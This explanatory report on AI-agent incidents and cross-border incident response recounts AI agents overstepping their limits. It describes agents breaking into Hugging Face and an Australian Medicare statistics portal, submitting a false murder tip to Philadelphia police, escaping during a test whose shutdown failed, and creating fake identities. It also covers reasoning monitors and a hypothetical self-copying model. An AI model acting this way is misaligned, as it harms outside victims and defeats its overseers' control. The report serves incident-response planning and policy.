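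Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it, but it does not conclude that developers should drop their filters.

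Here an open-weight model helped the victim recover, although such models can also make emergencies harder to handle. Developers could help even when their own models did not cause the emergency, by giving known incident responders access to models with fewer restrictions. An attacker could pose as a responder, so developers would need to check people's identities before an emergency. Hugging Face could manage without such help because it had the computers and AI engineers, which a hospital or small government agency would probably lack.

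### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that misbehaving agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Its new protocol is meant to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can decide to pause a test, isolate a system, contact affected parties or restart work.

OpenAI also expanded its use of monitors that read the models' written reasoning. The company wants these to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff investigated an alert but let the test continue.

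OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but not very strong evidence, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident. The September escape was a fairer test, and in that case the alert came promptly but the automatic shutdown failed.

The description of the new protocol mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate" and does not mention notifying governments. OpenAI may have other procedures for notifying them, but the next two cases suggest that developers need to plan this in advance.

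### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal research agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent struggled to find the published figures. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. The portal is separate from the systems that handle claims and personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

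OpenAI found the Medicare breach in mid-August, after the July incident at Hugging Face led it to review its records of what its agents had done, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That date comes from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

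OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Australia. At 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email described the weakness and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia had a security centre staffed around the clock, but the tip-off inbox was checked only once a day. Staff saw the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to verify the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday.

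The news then moved slowly within the government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The article adds that three other government systems may have been breached. Albanese also criticised OpenAI's use of a public inbox.

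OpenAI and the agency share the blame for the delay. OpenAI could have looked for a more suitable contact, or phoned when nobody replied. But a company in California may not know whom to call in Canberra, and the address it used was meant for reports of this kind. The agency had no quick way to recognise that this email, unlike most tips from the public, came from the company whose agent had carried out the break-in.

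The first notice may also have been wrong on an important point. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but EconoTimes reported that by October the company was saying the agent had obtained some. If the later account is right, the email gave Services Australia too little reason to change its passwords and keys at once. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so the recipient needs someone at the firm who can answer questions and send corrections.

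### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

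The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered on 28 September what had happened and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic published its own report two days later. The police, who had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

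The police's complaint combines two delays with different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. Hoefer likewise argues that the episode involves several separate intervals. Anthropic could have shortened the first delay by checking its agents' actions sooner. The second may have included time to investigate, choose the right contact and consult lawyers, though the company has not explained how it spent that time.

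Anthropic also notified the White House but has not said when. It had apparently done so by 9 October, when *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described how the company's reports had led the administration to take a more active role.

### Where the time went

Times in the table start from the first known intrusion or message. "Detection" means when the developer noticed, which may be later than when others did. Hugging Face found the intrusion several days before OpenAI did.

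| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| Victim noticed | About 13 July | After OpenAI's email | After Anthropic's notice |
| Developer noticed | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer told victim | 20 July | 10 September; staff saw it on 11 September | 7 October |
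| Government learned | US law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; date of any notice from OpenAI to US or EU authorities unknown | Services Australia as above; Prime Minister's office about 19 September | Police 7 October; White House apparently by 9 October |
| Public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September | 9 October |
| **Event to detection** | 8 days to the alert; 9 to the link | At most 54 days | 72 days |
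| **Detection to telling the victim** | About 1 day from the alert; same day as the link | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| **Detection to telling a government** | Unknown | At least 29 days | 9 days for the police; unknown for the White House |

Detection was the longest stage in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases, and probably in the Medicare case. OpenAI may have found the Medicare breach before 12 August, which would mean that detection took less time and telling Australia took more. A rule requiring firms to report incidents soon after discovering them would have helped most in the Medicare case. In Philadelphia, even a notice sent on the day of discovery would have reached the police 72 days after the tip.

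The true delays may be longer than these cases suggest, because the cases include only incidents that someone eventually found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another incident prompted it to look. Anthropic had also reviewed transcripts of its past security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither company can be sure that such a review catches every incident.

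In each case, the developer held evidence that the victim needed. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had records of what reached their own websites, but did not realise anything unusual had happened. Only the developers' records showed that an AI agent was responsible and what its task had been. Hugging Face detected its intruders without help, but could not identify them until OpenAI called.

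A government that runs the tests can obtain such evidence itself, without waiting for a developer to report it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests, as Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Some of the agents had created fake online identities. But this works only for models that developers let a government test, and only a few OpenAI staff used the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

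Direct contact between firms was fast once both had findings to compare. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on the day OpenAI called about the credentials, and nothing in either company's account suggests that a government arranged the call. It helped that both were AI companies with security teams working on the problem and that OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer. OpenAI had no such relationship with Services Australia, which took a day and a half to read OpenAI's email.

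The three incidents did not test international emergency response. In each case, the harm to the outside victim had ended before the developer told the victim about it. Only the Medicare case clearly required a company to warn a foreign government, and no group of countries had to act together. In a faster emergency, a developer might have to compare records with dozens of companies within an hour, some of them in countries where it had no contacts. The three cases give good reason to make sure that firms can be reached and have someone to call, but they provide much weaker evidence on whether firms should help direct a response across many countries.

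Most of the evidence also comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately, and according to Fortune (2026) they focused on how the agents had worked together. They did not investigate when OpenAI should have told other people. In the Philadelphia case, the date of detection comes only from Anthropic, as relayed by the police.

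The Medicare case has the best independent record, almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. The government released them after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and they show delays by both the government and OpenAI.

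## How do computer emergency response teams and the FIRST network work across borders?

When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal, it emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day. Computer security teams had a similar problem in the 1980s, when people with urgent news often did not know whom to call. They partly solved it by building a worldwide network whose members vet each other before an incident and keep each other's contact details.

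### From the Morris worm to FIRST

In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled a large part of the early internet. The people trying to stop it mostly worked separately and, according to a history published by FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, duplicated each other's work and produced conflicting solutions.

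The US government reacted within days. William Scherlis of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, and they agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), on 6 December. Its job was to respond to threats to the network, coordinate research, find and repair software flaws, and make users more aware of security.

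Other organisations soon set up teams, beginning with the US Department of Energy. Carnegie Mellon owns the name CERT, so the general term is computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. Each new team had its own funding, reporting rules and users, and the teams struggled to work across languages, time zones and technical conventions. In October 1989 another worm, WANK, spread through networks used by NASA and the Energy Department and exposed how poorly the teams communicated. The teams formed FIRST in 1990 to improve communication, although a FIRST slide presentation (2017) gives the founding year as 1989.

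### What a response team does

A CSIRT serves a defined group of users, called its constituency. A bank's team covers the bank, while a national team may cover government departments, power companies or the whole country. CERT NZ (2020), New Zealand's national team, notes that some teams instead cover a sector or a product. A software company's product team, for example, takes reports of flaws in the company's products and gets them fixed.

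The services listed on FIRST's application form include watching for intrusions, taking reports, analysing evidence, helping to repair damage and coordinating with others who have the same problem. Many teams also find and disclose software flaws, train staff and run exercises. Teams' powers vary. A company's own team can usually disconnect one of the company's servers, but a national team often has to persuade the server's owner to do it.

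National teams matter most when an incident crosses a border. Suppose a German hospital finds that an attack is coming from a rented server in Brazil. The hospital's staff do not know the company that owns the server and may not speak its language. They can ask Germany's national team for help. That team can contact its counterpart in Brazil, which can find the company and ask it to act. This requires no treaty or message between foreign ministries. But the company can refuse the request, and then the case goes to the police and slows down.

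This kind of relay would have suited the Medicare breach. FIRST requires every member team to provide an emergency phone number, and SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) lists the Australian Cyber Security Centre as a member. A developer with a team in FIRST could have phoned the centre and asked it to find the right people at Services Australia. The call might have got the warning read much sooner, though it would not have made OpenAI send it earlier.

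A phone number does not guarantee a quick answer, however. The minimum standard in the maturity test that FIRST uses is a human response to other teams' reports within two working days, and FIRST does not require even that for membership. An applicant can also leave its maximum response time blank. Many large teams work around the clock, but FIRST as a whole is more a directory and a community than an operational network whose members must act together at any hour.

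### Joining FIRST

To join FIRST, a team needs two existing members to sponsor it, and the main sponsor has to come from outside the team's parent organisation. FIRST (2023) sets out a 15-step procedure that it expects to take about seven months, although an experienced team can finish sooner.

A team applying to join FIRST begins by rating itself on a standard questionnaire with 11 compulsory items. For example, it must have a written mandate and must document what it is allowed to do for its constituency and what it is responsible for. The main sponsor then visits, in person or by video but not by phone, to review the team's people, tools and premises and check whether it can keep other members' information confidential. Both sponsors write letters of support. FIRST's staff and membership committee check the application, all member teams get a chance to object, and the board votes.

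Cost is a smaller obstacle. An old, undated flyer from FIRST lists an annual fee of $2,000 and an application fee of $800, with financial help for some teams. An AI developer could easily afford these fees even if they have since risen several times over.

The slow admission process limits how many people can help in a crisis. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of the field from 1989 to 2005, Slayton and Clarke (2020) describe a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers who might have helped. A network that admitted everyone quickly would have more people to help, but its members would share less with each other.

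FIRST grew from 387 teams in 83 countries in 2017 to 492 teams in 92 countries in 2019. By January 2026, according to SecurityBrief US, it had more than 820 teams in more than 110 countries. Dozens of countries still have no member.

Company and government teams are both full members of FIRST. Members include Google, Airbus, Samsung and South Africa's Standard Bank, as well as the Australian centre and the US agency CISA. FIRST reported in July that the board elected for 2026 has people from Cisco, the security firm ZeroFox, Japan's national coordination centre and CERT/CC. When the Ukrainian defence ministry's response team joined, the ministry said its next step was closer cooperation with the teams at Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, and Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Defence's Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member* presents this as one of the main benefits. In this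 field, at least, governments have long treated firms as colleagues in incident response and not merely as sources of information.

### What members share, and how

FIRST members get a mailing list that reaches every team, and a profile of each team with its contacts, the users it serves, and its hours and services. Teams can also register encryption keys. One team can use another's key to send a message that only the other can read, and to check that a reply came from that team. This matters in a crisis because an attacker may be reading the victim's ordinary email.

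Teams also need to tell recipients what they may do with a warning. They usually use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains. The current version has four labels, one of which also has a stricter form (FIRST, 2022).

| Label | Who may see the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
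| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender chooses the label and can add restrictions, and a recipient needs the sender's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows. The strict form of amber dates from 2022. CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) lists it as one of two major changes, along with the replacement of "white" by "clear". A security company might use plain amber so that a recipient can protect its own customers, and the strict form if sharing the information with those customers would alert the attacker.

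FIRST strongly recommends that members support TLP but does not require it, and TLP itself sets no penalty for ignoring a label. A team that ignored one would mostly risk getting fewer warnings in future.

Common names and formats save time too. If two teams refer to a software flaw by its CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide catalogue, they know they are discussing the same flaw. A CISA official told FIRST's podcast in 2026 that more than 500 organisations could assign these numbers, up from 26. Teams can also exchange machine-readable lists of suspicious files and network addresses, which their security software can start looking for immediately.

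FIRST also runs training, conferences and exercises. At its 2026 conference, John Hollenberger of the security company Fortinet presented a type of exercise that gives a team several crises at the start, because real incidents seldom arrive in a neat order. A post on FIRST's site the following month, based on hundreds of operations and exercises, described familiar weaknesses, including response plans too dense to use and confusion about who has authority to decide.

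### The Conficker Working Group

The response to the Conficker worm in 2009 is one of the best-documented cases of firms organising a worldwide effort largely by themselves. The main account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It relies on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so it is well informed but partly a self-assessment.

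The Conficker worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows in November 2008. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. The worm turned millions of computers into a botnet, a group of machines that an attacker can control remotely, though at first they were mostly idle.

Each day, an infected computer used a formula to generate 250 domain names and tried to visit them for instructions. The worm's author could run the same formula, register one of the names and put new instructions there. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the names in advance and register them first. They could not use the names to tell the computers to delete the worm, because the author had used encryption to block anyone else's commands.

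A security firm had tried the same tactic on an earlier botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. It registered the domain names for about two weeks until it ran out of money, and the botnet's owners took back control. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft and others approached the companies that run .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz in January 2009. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, agreed to waive its fees. It said nobody had asked it to do this before.

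The group that formed around this effort eventually listed 30 members, including competing antivirus companies such as Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, as well as Cisco, Facebook, Georgia Tech and an information-sharing centre for the IT industry. The group grew out of the same sort of network as FIRST, although FIRST was not listed as a member and did not run the operation. Many of the core members already knew each other from vetted mailing lists, and one estimated that 80 to 90% of the names would reappear in any similar effort.

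A second version of the Conficker worm had added domain names ending in .cn, China's country code. The Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a public holiday and blocked the names, although members had expected trouble getting Beijing's cooperation. Sharing data on infected machines between China and the United States was harder and caused friction within the group. By 12 February the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

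#### From 250 names to 50,000

The worm's author responded in late February with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 116 endings, 110 of which were country codes such as .hn for Honduras. The group now had about three weeks to arrange for registries around the world to block 200 times as many names.

The longer list also made each missed name less useful to the author. Computers with the earlier versions tried all 250 names, so a single name that the group missed could in principle have reached every one of them. A computer with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so its chance of finding any one missed name on a given day was 500/50,000, or 1%. With a million such computers, one missed name would reach about 10,000 of them that day. The author could reach more by registering many missed names, but missing a name was still more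 dangerous with the old 250-name lists.

ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency effort with all the country registries, and it spent March reaching them through whatever contacts it had. Some registries said they needed court orders before they could block names that were already registered. One accused ICANN of threatening it. Nearly all cooperated in the end, and the group blocked every name on 1 April. Afterwards ICANN began to arrange a security contact at each registry, which would have saved time if it had been done by February.

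Blocking domain names could also harm legitimate businesses, because the formula sometimes produced names they already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers were due to visit it on 13 March. The airline redirected the traffic to a server run by the group. In a few other cases, the group shut down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it after the owner complained. The group made these decisions without oversight from any regulator.

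#### What went wrong

The group failed to register two or three domain names in March because of human error (the Rendon report gives both figures). Over that month, nearly a million computers moved from the older versions to version C. On about 8 April, the author used a feature of version C that let infected computers pass updates directly to each other without using domain names. The author installed spam software and fake antivirus programs on them.

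Members of the group thought their greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. This claim is well supported for the computers with older versions, which were by far the majority. It is less convincing for version C, because the author reached computers running it even though the group had blocked all the domain names. No one knows what the author would have done without opposition, and the Rendon Group itself remarks that the author did not seem to try very hard.

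The group did little to clean infected computers. A year after the worm first appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had the older versions, and the number was not falling. Some members called this part of the work an "absolute failure". Owners had to install the patch themselves, many did not know their computers were infected, and people with pirated copies of Windows were less likely to update. The group could write to internet providers but had no power to make anyone act. Because so many computers stayed infected, it had to keep registering domain names indefinitely, and some country registries eventually stopped helping.

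The US government played a small role. It had paid for some of the research that let the group work out the formula, but its own response team, US-CERT, did not join the mailing list until mid-March. One member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Law enforcement agencies from several countries followed the discussion without formally contributing. Members complained that they gave the government information and received none in return, and that officials had presented the group's research in classified briefings without crediting them.

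The members disagreed about whether the US government should have done more. Several thought it should support such groups without leading them, since American leadership would make cooperation with other countries more political. But every member who discussed law enforcement wanted more of it, because only the police could catch the author. The police had not identified anyone by the time the report appeared.

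The response to Conficker is good evidence that firms can act together in over a hundred countries when they can fix the problem through their own systems and contracts. Registries, for example, could block domain names because they controlled registration. The firms could not make progress on tasks that required authority over other people's computers or over a criminal.

Most of the members wanted a small group to form for each threat, with mailing lists, trusted contacts and perhaps two to five paid staff already in place. They did not ask for a permanent organisation to manage every threat. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, from June 2009, also singles out trust as critical to the Conficker effort. Many members had worked on Conficker in their spare time, and exhaustion was one of their main complaints. One thought that another malicious program, Zeus, had grown so large partly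 because everyone was busy with Conficker.

### Suspensions from the network

Disputes between governments can disrupt a network that depends on trust and shared information. In September 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese telecoms company Huawei after the United States tightened its export rules. Sharing technical information about a security flaw with Huawei might have counted as an illegal export. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2019) presents the suspension as one of several effects of the US decision to blacklist the company.

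FIRST was unhappy about suspending Huawei. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, said that people should work to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders, as quoted in Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. TechNode (2019) pointed out that the suspension could put Huawei's many users at risk, since FIRST members share intelligence about threats. Other Chinese companies remained members, and TechNode named Alibaba as one of them. FIRST called Huawei's suspension temporary, but it is unclear whether the company has rejoined.

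In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended Russian teams as well. The security company Kaspersky confirmed that its industrial security team, Kaspersky ICS CERT, was among them. The team's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) argues that the decision damaged the trust on which the community relies. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet strongly critical of US foreign policy, also lists the teams of Russia's central bank, the telecoms group Rostelecom and others as suspended, and reports that FIRST suspended Belarusian members too. The list is consistent with Kaspersky's statement, but the magazine is a weak source for the details.

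The Russian teams' current status is also uncertain. Ransomware.live's July 2026 list, *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation* (2026), still names FIRST as its source for several of them, including the central bank's team. This shows that the teams are in FIRST's records, but suspended members would be too.

One argument for the suspensions is that members share information about unpatched vulnerabilities, and some had reason to fear that Russian teams would pass it to the people attacking Ukraine. But worms also spread through sanctioned countries, so excluding those countries' teams can make an outbreak harder to contain. The group that fought Conficker in 2009 included the Russian company Kaspersky, and its operation would have had a gap if it had excluded China's registry.

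An AI network would face this problem from the start. Huawei also designs AI processors and sells cloud services, and Alibaba trains some of the best-known Chinese models, so a network without such firms would lack people who might have to stop a model. Suspended members can still talk to others informally or through governments, but they lose the verified, routine channel meant to save time. To keep that channel open during a political crisis, the founders of an AI network would do well to get a clear exemption for emergency warnings in advance, since FIRST had to work out its legal position after the rules changed.

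### What response teams are doing about AI

The CSIRT community has begun to work on AI, mostly as a computer security issue. FIRST has a special interest group that shares ways for defenders to use language models and studies how attackers use them. FIRST's *AI Security SIG* also lists poisoned training data, leaks from models and attacks on models as subjects for the group. It does not mention agents that break into systems without an attacker directing them. FIRST's technical meeting in Amsterdam in March 2027 will focus on AI with the same emphasis, with one track on AI in attack and another on AI in defence.

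Carnegie Mellon, where CERT/CC began, started an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023, which was fully operational by October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team borrows its structure and rules of engagement from ordinary CSIRTs. It deals with flaws in AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, including ordinary software bugs, inputs designed to fool a model, and attacks that combine the two. This work is useful, but a team set up for it would need to change considerably before it could coordinate a response to a runaway commercial agent.

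Some of the people who would need to cooperate met in May 2026 at NIST's workshop on AI incidents, which included staff from Google, Hugging Face, Carnegie Mellon, the Frontier Model Forum and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Nelson (2026) considered how NIST might update its standard guidance for response teams in a workshop contribution titled *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. He noted that an AI system can be the target of an incident, which the existing definition covers, or that an attacker can use it to deceive people. The US guidance of October 2026 covers incidents that the AI system itself causes, but it is a separate document for developers.

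### What would carry over to an AI emergency

Contacts are the easiest part of this system to copy. Developers and cloud providers could enrol their security teams in FIRST, as Google has done, without waiting for a new organisation. But whoever answers a call would need to be able to reach someone who can stop a model, and in an AI firm that may be a researcher outside the security team. FIRST already asks what authority a team has over its constituency. A sponsor could also ask a developer's team something more specific, such as whether the person on duty overnight may halt a training run.

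A sponsor could also ask to see a plan for AI incidents, and a site visit would be a natural time to do so. Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, presented the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) at the NIST workshop. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, and that an organisation decide beforehand who makes decisions and how to preserve evidence.

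The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) would need no changes for use in AI emergencies. If an unreleased model had copied itself onto rented computers, its developer could send cloud providers the sizes of the model's files under TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The providers' staff could then search for the files without telling customers, one of whom might be running the copy. The developer could also share a general description of the escape with other developers under TLP:GREEN.

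The technical side of the work transfers less well to AI emergencies. Copies of a worm are often identical or nearly so, and security software can recognise them by a signature such as a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. An AI agent may write different code each time it attacks, so it has no fixed signature. The files of a stolen model do have hashes, but even a tiny change to a file changes its hash, and a cloud provider may be unable to look at a customer's files.

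Some familiar clues will still work, such as the stolen credentials and server address that tied OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Any CSIRT would know how to compare these clues and can share them today. They will be more useful when an agent uses accounts or machines that someone recognises than when it keeps moving to new ones.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw that Conficker exploited before the worm appeared, but an AI emergency may have no such patch. If an agent breaks in through a flaw in ordinary software, the software's maker can fix that flaw, as JFrog did, but the agent can still look for another. Changing how a model behaves may require new training, and the developer would then have to test whether it worked.

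However, the developer of a closed model doesn't have to wait for millions of customers to install a patch, as Microsoft had to during the Conficker outbreak. The situation with open-weight models is closer to Conficker, because old copies stay in use.

Speed is another difference. Conficker's code contained the new version's start date, which gave the group about three weeks to find its contacts. A team that applied to join FIRST on the day an AI emergency began would become a member about seven months later. Vetting and any agreements about who will stop what therefore have to be completed well before an emergency.

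A neutral party may be the hardest part of the Conficker response to reproduce in an AI incident. The companies fighting Conficker competed with each other and did not want a rival to hold their data, so they stored it at Georgia Tech, which had no security products to sell. That data mainly showed which computers had tried to contact the blocked domain names. The logs from an AI incident could include customers' conversations and details of an unreleased model, which a developer would be much more reluctant to give to a university. Also, no member of the Conficker group had created the worm, whereas in a control incident the firm with the best evidence is usually the one whose agent caused the problem, and it would be asking others to trust its account.

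## How do sector information-sharing centres work, and where does the plan for an AI one stand?

The companies that fought Conficker had to improvise a neutral place for their shared data, but several industries have a permanent one, called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). An ISAC collects warnings from firms in its sector, removes the senders' names if they wish, and passes the warnings to the others. In July 2025 the US government announced that it would create an ISAC for AI.

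### How an ISAC handles a warning

Sector information-sharing centres go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the country's banks, power lines and telephone networks, which had come to depend on computers. The directive told officials to encourage these companies to set up a centre that would gather reports of attacks and weaknesses, remove sensitive details, and send the results to both industry and the government. It left the design to the companies, but suggested they borrow ideas from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Most sectors ended up building their own centre, and the United States now has more than two dozen.

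The financial sector opened the first ISAC, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It is a non-profit that its members pay for and govern. It admits banks, insurers, payment companies and similar firms after verifying their identity, and charges them by size. On an older price list, annual fees ranged from a few hundred dollars for a small bank to about $50,000 for the largest. FS-ISAC has several thousand members and says they hold about $100 trillion in assets across 75 countries, which makes it unusually international for an ISAC.

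Suppose a bank in Ohio discovers an AI agent logging in to its payment system with stolen keys. The bank's security staff file a report through FS-ISAC's private portal, listing the network addresses the agent used and what it did. They choose a Traffic Light Protocol label and decide whether to attach the bank's name. An analyst on the 24-hour watch desk checks the report, removes anything that could identify the bank, compares it with other reports and sends it to members with advice. A bank in Singapore can then search its own logs for the same addresses. If it finds them and reports back, the analyst knows the attack is spreading.

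FS-ISAC also sets a threat level for the whole sector. In September 2012, when attackers were flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, it raised the level from "elevated" to "high". Banks that were hit first could describe the traffic to banks that had not yet been attacked.

ISACs also exchange warnings with the government and with other sectors. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes established procedures through which officials give ISACs sensitive intelligence and receive reports in return. (IT-ISAC is the information technology industry's centre and belonged to the Conficker group.) The National Council of ISACs connects the sectors, so a warning from a bank can reach hospitals.

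A centre funded by its members' fees has some independence from politics. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves American state and local governments, relied on federal money instead. It has lost that money and thousands of members, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Local governments that drop out lose its ransomware alerts and advice, and may find it harder to get affordable cyber insurance.

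### Do members contribute, or only receive?

An ISAC has nothing to pass on unless some of its members report, and each member has a reason to leave that to others. A warning mostly helps firms the attacker has not reached yet, while the sender has to write it and risk news of the attack leaking. The economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analysed this free-rider problem in 2003 and concluded that firms would share too little without some extra incentive.

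ISACs publish little about how many of their members contribute. There are better figures for a related government system, Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security and outside organisations use to exchange machine-readable warnings. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending anything through it. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of warnings on the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

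ISAC members may share more than this. A bank may well trust a government feed less than an analyst whose salary it helps to pay. But the figures suggest that a free channel with legal protection is not enough to make firms contribute.

Information sharing in finance can also work when many members report nothing. A small bank that never reports can still block an internet address that a large bank has linked to an attack, and with thousands of members, somebody usually notices an attack early. But only a handful of developers train the most capable AI models, and each holds logs that nobody else has. If two of them reported nothing, an AI centre would miss much of the information it was meant to collect.

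### The law that protects sharing

Firms that share warnings worry that customers will sue them over leaked data, or that competition authorities will ask why rivals are exchanging information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses both concerns. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the act shields companies from liability when they monitor networks or share signs of a cyber threat or ways to defend against one. It also gives them antitrust and confidentiality protections and limits what regulators can do with the information. Sharing is voluntary, and a company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

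The act's definitions concern threats to computer systems, so they fit some AI incidents better than others. When an agent breaks into a server, the methods and addresses it used probably qualify. The definitions fit less well when an agent causes trouble without defeating any security measure, as Anthropic's did when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He would still like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers.

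The act's future is uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also reports that experts want a long-term renewal, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The act was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026, but a temporary funding law that took effect on 2 September extended it to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). As of 5 December, it is still in force.

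Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to bypass him. The groups want a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. They gave AI as a reason for urgency, according to Geller (2026) in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

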